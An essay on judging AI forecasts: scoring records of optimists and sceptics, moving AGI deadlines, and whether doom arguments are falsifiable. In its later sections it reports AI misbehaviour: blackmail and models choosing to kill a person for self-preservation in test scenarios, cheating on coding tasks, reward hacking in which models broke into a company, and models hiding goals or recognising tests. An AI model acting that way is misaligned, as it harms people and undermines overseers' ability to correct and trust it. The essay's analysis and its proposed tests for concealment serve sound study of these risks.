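Kurzweil's supporters credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu marked the same list and got 7%. A few borderline cases can't explain a gap that large, so judging which score is right requires looking at some of the predictions. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this around 2029, about eighteen years later than he first predicted.

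Luu found that the worst forecasters applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. This agrees with what Tetlock found about hedgehogs, although Luu says he did nearly all of his grading before reading other people's research on the subject. The better forecasters he looked at knew one field in detail and had studied their own mistakes. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making cautious predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones.

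The comparison isn't fair, as Luu partly admits. He took the futurists from somebody else's list but chose the good forecasters from memory. He also left out predictions that something "may" happen, so people got no credit for expressing doubt. Caplan's perfect score depends on finding people willing to bet rashly against him, and it shows that he is good at spotting bad bets, not that he knows what will happen.

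The State of AI Report has graded its own forecasts since 2018. Of the 69 whose deadlines have passed, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48% (57% with half credit for partial hits). That rate is very impressive if the base rate for such events is one in ten, but shows no skill if it is one in two. The report gives no probabilities, so readers have to guess which is closer. It does include its misses, though, and readers can check the old editions to make sure none has been left out.

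In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts for probabilities. One question was when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. On that question and three others about standard AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

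Someone who gives 0.097 to an event that then happens scores 0.82 on that question, and someone who gives 0.246 scores 0.57, against 0.25 for saying 0.5. So some of the best general forecasters in the world did much worse than a coin, and people who knew the field did badly too but less so. The four questions are closely related, so this may be one mistake made four times. It was an expensive one, because the institute's sceptics about AI risk were mostly superforecasters. (The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, but most of its questions are about 2027 and later.)

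The best-known people who expect fast AI progress are people who fear it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to outperform people at everything. In early 2026 they graded the scenario's first year and estimated that progress on the things they could measure had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario puts in October 2027 would happen in early 2029. The forecast can fairly be called a miss, but it was closer than Zitron's forecast of no progress.

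In the widest comparison so far, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July.

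Todd's figures include a bad miss of his own, although he is more bullish on AI than most people and this may have biased his scoring. He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. A better objection is that the figures cover a single period of a year and a half. If a common cause speeds up AI progress in many areas during that period, the most optimistic forecasters score well on dozens of questions at once, but they would have scored badly on all of them if progress had slowed.

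### How much depends on the marker

People who grade their own predictions are tempted to be lenient, which can affect the grading scheme as well as the grades. In *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, Miessler had his AI system grade ten years of his statements. The first version used ten categories, and readers noticed that seven of them were ways of being right. He cut the list to five and started again.

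An opponent who scores someone's predictions is tempted to mark too harshly, as the Reddit user's reading of Zitron on OpenAI shows. But an opponent will at least look for the failures that a friendly marker forgets. The best scoring probably comes from an opponent who publishes the original quotations, so that anyone can catch a misreading.

Chatbots can mark forecasts quickly, but they don't always give the same marks. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, dantaylorwatt asked three chatbots to mark the same forecasts. For the forecast that Meta would bring AI image and video generation to the masses, ChatGPT and Claude gave 7 out of 10, and Gemini gave 9. That difference may not matter much for one forecast, but consistently generous marking would change the result over 2,218 claims. Even when chatbots agree, that is weak evidence that the mark is right, because they were trained on much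 of the same text.

Forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems because the questions, probabilities and scoring rules are all set before the answers are known. But their questions are narrow, and nobody at the 2022 tournament had to say whether AI was overhyped. The people who shape public opinion also mostly don't enter. The tournaments therefore show how well superforecasters predict AI, while supporters and opponents still judge the predictions of Zitron, Musk and Marcus.

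### Which view predicted best

No side has done best on everything. The results divide fairly clearly by the type of question:

| Question | Who has predicted best so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How well AI would do at mathematics and programming | Optimists | The 2022 tournament, Todd's comparison, and Zitron's claim that AI had peaked |
| How many people would use and pay for it | Optimists, including the companies | Gemini's users, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic |
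| Whether it would be reliable | Specific sceptics | Marcus's technical claims up to early 2026 |
| When AGI, robotaxis and useful home robots would arrive | Specific sceptics | Brooks's dates and Musk's missed ones |
| When AI shares would fall | Nobody clearly | Marcus was right about Oracle in 2025 but early about the industry in 2023 |

General scepticism, the view that the technology was near its limits and the demand wasn't real, has the worst record of the three. These sceptics were wrong on the questions where they differed most from everyone else. They may yet be right about share prices, but so may many people who think AI works. The Argument describes a more careful financial doubt, which even someone who accepts all of AI's results in mathematics could share. It draws on an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that OpenAI earned money from running GPT-5, but not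 enough to repay the cost of training it before the next model replaced it.

Sceptics who made specific predictions did well when they disputed a rival's promise to deliver something by a date, partly because such promises could be easy to predict against. If Musk announces a million robotaxis for next year, someone can make a better forecast without knowing much about cars. Caplan likewise did well by choosing his opponents. Sceptics had more trouble when they had to make their own forecasts of what AI would be unable to do in two years.

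Optimists have done best on tasks done inside a computer, where a company can try something thousands of times and check the answers easily. They have done worst on tasks in kitchens, on roads and in homes, and on anything called AGI. Marcus and Brooks would both say this is no coincidence. One would also expect it from Marcus's narrower account of the October mathematics, although most of these predictions were made before he offered it and nobody chose them to test it. His forecast that home robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026 fits the same pattern and seems to be holding so far.

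The result also depends on when the comparison is made. Someone who compared the two sides at the end of 2021, with the robotaxi deadlines missed and ChatGPT a year away, would have sided with the sceptics. The same comparison in late 2026 favours the optimists, mostly because of two years of very fast progress. Neither date is a natural place to stop counting, so neither result is a good reason to pick one side for good.

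## The same charge against predictions of AGI and of catastrophe

AI enthusiasts can also protect their views from any result, by moving their deadlines or blaming users for AI's failures. People who warn that AI will kill everyone are similarly accused of treating both good and bad behaviour by AI systems as bad news.

### Deadlines that move

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared the two statements and said that Musk had quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. Mehta (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* that by late September Musk's date was the end of 2027 or 2028.

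Musk's August forecast is bold and falsifiable. It will be false if the best people still beat AI at even one digital task on 1 January 2028. But no missed deadline can refute the looser claim that AGI is near if its defenders respond to each one by setting another.

A forecaster can reason correctly and still move her deadline every year. Suppose she thinks that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. Each January until it arrives, she will give an even chance of AGI by the end of December, so her date slips by a year each year. But her probability for a fixed deadline falls as years pass without AGI. At the start of 2026 she gives a 75% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, and if AGI doesn't arrive in 2026, she lowers that to 50%.

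She would be wrong to keep trusting the 50% estimate. Suppose a rival view puts the chance at 5% a year, and she began with even odds between the two. Two quiet years have a probability of 0.5², or 0.25, on her view and 0.95², or 0.90, on the rival view, so her confidence in her own view should fall from 50% to 22%. Other evidence can restore it. AI has improved greatly since April 2024, and Musk may have had good grounds for a new date, but in his one-sentence post he neither gave them nor mentioned the old date.

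The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also changes its dates, but it moves them both earlier and later and gives reasons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of the reasons were measurements, such as METR's newer results on the length of task that AI can complete. A more subjective reason was that a new model had impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought that an automated programmer would have to manage tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year. By August the group had a better method, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded there that it was unclear what length of task would be enough, and began to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers.

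The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the probability of a speed-up that large had been below 4%. They wrote that the model had been wrong and listed possible reasons. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both.

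Forecasters who publish an outcome that their own model gave a 4% chance are letting evidence count against it. But a model that failed so soon is a weak basis for the next forecast, and METR's estimate is rough. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. If companies slow down a little and 2027 passes without the researcher it predicts, both sides could claim to be right, so the group should say now how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast.

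Some deadlines seem to move only because a forecaster's most likely year is compared with a median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 15% chance in each of the next two years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the total doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median, but admitted that it hadn't published the matching figures very prominently.

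Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made this claim testable by writing a definition precise enough that the prediction could fail. Redwood gave the prediction a probability of about 6% and wished that Anthropic had also made interim predictions, which would have let everyone see whether the forecast was on track before the deadline. Interim predictions, such as which research tasks AI will do by a given date, also make it harder for a forecaster to postpone the deadline later.

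### "You're prompting it wrong"

Scott Jenson, a designer who once managed Google's mobile design group, often finds that language models perform worse than promised. When he says so online, enthusiasts tell him "you're prompting it wrong". In *Hype is a Business Tool*, Jenson (2025) objects that blaming the user is close to a cardinal sin for a product designer.

Enthusiasts who blame a failure on the prompt are sometimes right, because the wording of a request can change the result. But people often give this answer without looking at the prompt. The claim that some prompt would have worked has the same form as Popper's example of a ceremony that summons the devil. No number of failed prompts can refute it, because the next one might work.

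The enthusiast can test the reply "you're prompting it wrong" by writing prompts for the same tasks as the user. The two sides agree on a model and twenty new tasks, allow one attempt at each, and ask someone who doesn't know who wrote which prompt to mark the answers. If the user's prompts succeed on five tasks and the enthusiast's on sixteen, the user was prompting it wrong. If the scores are five and six, prompting wasn't the problem. Even if the enthusiast scores sixteen, the user's five would count against an advertisement that promised good results to anyone who typed a question.

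Jenson has a catch-all explanation of his own. He writes that executives make alarming remarks, such as "most jobs will disappear", only to keep the money flowing. It is hard to think of a remark he couldn't explain this way.

### Stories of doom

The best-known version of the charge against people who warn of catastrophe is Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay published on the website of the AI company Mechanize on 25 November 2025. It is a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its makers want, much as nobody could have predicted from evolution that people would enjoy ice cream. It also argues that once such an AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own goals.

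Barnett and colleagues object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat the behaviour of today's models. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and antisemitic outbursts by Musk's Grok. But if a model insists that it is friendly, they call that "just not very much evidence" about what is inside it, because its makers trained it until it said so. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say something similar about a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

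The charge is a little too strong. In the passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares don't treat friendliness as confirmation. They treat it as weak evidence against them, which can be coherent. Suppose a model with alien drives would misbehave seriously in testing with a probability of 0.3, and a model without them with a probability of 0.1. Misbehaviour then raises the probability of alien drives from 0.5 to 0.75, and good behaviour lowers it to 0.44. Good behaviour has to count for something, though, by conservation of expected evidence. Millions of friendly conversations count for more than one, but for much less than millions of independent tests, because companies trained the same few models to be friendly in all of them. (Nobody has trained office workers in bulk to hand out cookies.)

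Barnett and colleagues have a better point about the bad behaviour. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person, so a model that learned from human writing might do all six things without any alien drives. If the incidents are equally likely under both theories, they aren't evidence for one over the other. They are evidence against a third view, that it is easy to make AI nice, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the companies. But "human drives" could also explain almost any behaviour, because people have done nearly everything, from acts of kindness to genocide. The theory needs to specify which human behaviour to expect from a model and how often.

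The essay also disputes the comparison with evolution. Evolution can shape a brain only through genes, which hold very little information compared with the brain. Training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, which Barnett and colleagues think is more like human learning. For example, one can predict that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will condemn it too. This argument is about how training works, so it would matter just as much if Yudkowsky and Soares had made testable predictions.

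The investor Marc Andreessen's dismissal is broader. *Why They Disagree* lists his premises: claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and the stories contradict themselves by imagining an AI that can destroy the world but can't cope with a bug or a badly written rule. The first and last complaints are hard to reconcile, because a self-contradictory claim rules out every outcome, while an unfalsifiable one rules out no observable outcome. The stories don't really contradict themselves either, because a system can be very good at reaching a goal that nobody should have given it. The premise about extraordinary claims is reasonable, but applying it to extinction requires a reason to think extinction improbable in the first place.

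### What people could see beforehand

In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to ask whether anyone can create an AI that stays friendly after surpassing human intelligence. The only direct test of that question is to build an AI that surpasses human intelligence, which they want to prevent. If that caused a final catastrophe, nobody would be left to record the result or repeat the test.

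Barnett and colleagues accept this and ask only for predictions about earlier systems. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth can say where it should appear in the sky tonight. Similarly, if training gives AI goals that nobody intended, weaker models should show signs of this, such as threatening people who try to replace them, cheating, and trying to get around restrictions.

There have been such signs. Besides the blackmail and cheating, in a scenario that Anthropic invented, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Such a scenario can show that a model will do something, but not how often it would do it in ordinary use. But OpenAI's models broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

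In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026), Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues call the break-in "reward hacking", which means performing a task in a way the designers didn't intend. They point out that even a Roomba vacuum cleaner does this. They hold OpenAI fully responsible because it had trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks without adequate supervision. They think the facts lend no support to the idea that more capable models will probably destroy humanity.

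They are right that nothing here requires malice, but the warning doesn't depend on malice. Yudkowsky and Soares predict systems that pursue ends nobody intended, and reward hacking is a small example. With the safeguards off, a break-in was fairly likely whether or not AI will kill everyone, so it is only weak evidence that AI will. It is stronger evidence against the belief that the restrictions would hold.

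Other findings favour the optimists. Barnett and colleagues note that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because OpenAI released them, saw problems and fixed them. They add that the behaviours on Yudkowsky and Soares's list are rare. METR's low estimate of the risk from Anthropic's July models is little evidence for either side, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the danger to come from much more powerful systems.

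The two sides disagree most about the transition from weak AI to AI too powerful to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get one try, because methods developed on weak AI must work the first time on the powerful kind. Barnett and colleagues doubt the line is so sharp. They say Microsoft is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but can't take over the world, and that AI should pass through a similar stage in which people can notice problems and fix them.

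If Barnett and colleagues are right, a fix that works on one generation of models should usually work on the next, or need only small repairs. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, fixes should fail more often as models become more capable, and the increase should be visible well before any catastrophe. To test this, both sides could write down the failure rate they expect for next year's models.

Researchers can also test for concealment without relying on a model's statements about itself. They can give it the same task with and without clues that it is being tested, and compare its behaviour. This is harder if models are good at recognising tests, as Coxon says they are. Or researchers can train some models to have a hidden goal, and see whether a method that examines the network's internal workings can identify them. Suppose the method catches 80% of those models and wrongly flags 10% of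 the others. Someone who gives a new model a 30% chance of having a hidden goal should raise that to 77% if the method flags it and lower it to 9% if it doesn't.

A goal that arises by accident may be harder to find than one that researchers planted, so the true figures could be worse. But anyone who thinks a model is hiding its goals should say beforehand how much a test that finds no hidden goal would change their mind. If they say that a sufficiently clever AI would fool every possible method, their claim is like the one about Flew's undetectable gardener, which no observation could count against.

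### Warnings with a number

Some warnings come with a probability and a deadline. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from the wider damage. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complains that such writers obscure the threat with dry qualifiers. But the details make this warning easier to score. Shlegeris included the release of bioweapons and the start of major wars, which many people could survive and report.

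A quiet year would still prove little. It has a probability of 0.8 if Shlegeris's figure is right and about 1 if a sceptic is right, so someone undecided between them would lower their confidence in Shlegeris's figure only from 50% to 44%. If each year began with a new 20% warning, five quiet years would lower that confidence to 25%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is even harder to test this way, because 10% spread evenly is about 1% a year, and a quiet year would hardly change anyone's mind.

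In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. The deadline is clear, but "potential" could mean a 2% chance or a 50% chance, and nobody can score the warning without knowing which.

### Arguments that rule out too much

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, thinks there is no prediction to score. In a video for the institute, she says that fears of AI smarter than people by 2030 depend on machines soon learning to build better machines. She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations this would take, because nobody knows how to build a machine smarter than people, and anyone who knew would already have built one. She concludes that there is "no rational basis for concern".

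Olle Häggström, who works at the same institute, replied on 7 November in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026). He objects that the argument would apply equally to every other future invention, because it uses nothing about AI except that the technology doesn't exist yet. Economists would have no rational basis for forecasting growth either, he argues, since they expect most of it to come from new technology.

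Häggström's best example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. In August 1939 Szilard and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him what nuclear weapons might do. Nobody knew how to build a bomb then, so Hattiangadi's argument would imply that the letter was baseless.

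Häggström chose a technology that worked, but many imagined machines never did. That would matter if he were estimating how often such forecasts come true, but he needs only one reasonable forecast of an unbuilt machine to show that the argument fails. His example also suggests that a better standard is the evidence available before the machine is built. By August 1939 physicists had seen uranium atoms split, which was good evidence that a weapon was possible long before anyone had a design.

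Hattiangadi makes a stronger case in the essay with Dubhashi and others, published three days before Häggström's reply. The essay responds to a paper by Alan Chan and others that predicts full automation of AI research by 2028, followed by superhuman AI. Hattiangadi and colleagues point out that progress could stall in the design of models, hardware, data or training environments, or for lack of some discovery about the mind. This argument is about AI in particular, so Häggström's objection doesn't apply, and it is a good reason to distrust a confident date.

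It isn't a good reason for their conclusion that any rational estimate of the chance of doom should be "minuscule". Suppose each of the four areas they name has an independent 30% chance of holding AI back past 2030. The chance that none of them does is 0.7⁴, or 24%. For that chance to fall below 1%, each area would need about a 69% chance of holding AI back, and the essay gives no reason to put it so high. Doom is less likely than superhuman AI, since it also requires the AI to be dangerous and people to lose control of it, but those extra conditions need a separate argument.

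They also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people if people can't. But people already build machines that do what their builders can't, as OpenAI's mathematics release showed. They write that there is "no evidence" that AI could soon work out how to achieve AGI, but there is some. METR estimates that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research. That estimate is far from proof, but it is the kind of evidence Szilard had in 1939, which also fell short of a design.

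*Studies of artificial general intelligence*, a description of Hattiangadi's own research project, is more cautious. It leaves open whether it is alarmist to fear extinction or naive to ignore that fear, and notes that researchers don't agree on what AGI is or how to recognise it. This disagreement is equally a reason to distrust the estimates "minuscule" and "by 2030".

Newport (2026) has a similar difficulty in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He writes that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines, and that we are "many, many key technical innovations away" from them. If nobody knows how to build them, it is hard to see how he knows how far away they are. His claim that making language models larger won't be nearly enough is more useful, because larger models could prove it wrong.

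### Why a shared fault doesn't make two views equal

Suppose two people refuse to show their bank statements. One claims to have £500 and the other £500 million. Neither has offered evidence, but the first claim is far more probable. Similarly, "it's all hype" and "AI will kill everyone" might both fit everything in this year's news. The news would then not change the odds between them, but those odds needn't have been even to begin with.

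It helps to divide the larger views into parts, as Williams (2026) does in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* with what he calls the superintelligence perspective. On this view, AI will automate AI research within a few years, then quickly surpass people at nearly everything, and then transform the world. Williams says each step combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Musk's missed date of 2025 counts against his sense of speed, but it is little evidence against the direction, since AI did become much more capable in those years.

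Barnett and colleagues can't treat their own view as the default either. They expect people to notice problems with AI and correct them in time, but nobody can check in advance whether the final correction will come in time, just as nobody can check in advance whether the final catastrophe will happen. To choose between the two views, a reader has to judge how training shapes a model's goals and how well fixes have carried over so far.

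How probable a danger must be before people act on it is a separate question. A homeowner who thinks there is a 1 in 300 chance of a fire this year may sensibly buy insurance without believing the house will burn down. But the price she should pay depends on whether the chance is 1 in 300 or 1 in 300,000, and she won't learn which it is by showing that her neighbour, who never buys insurance, also reasons badly.
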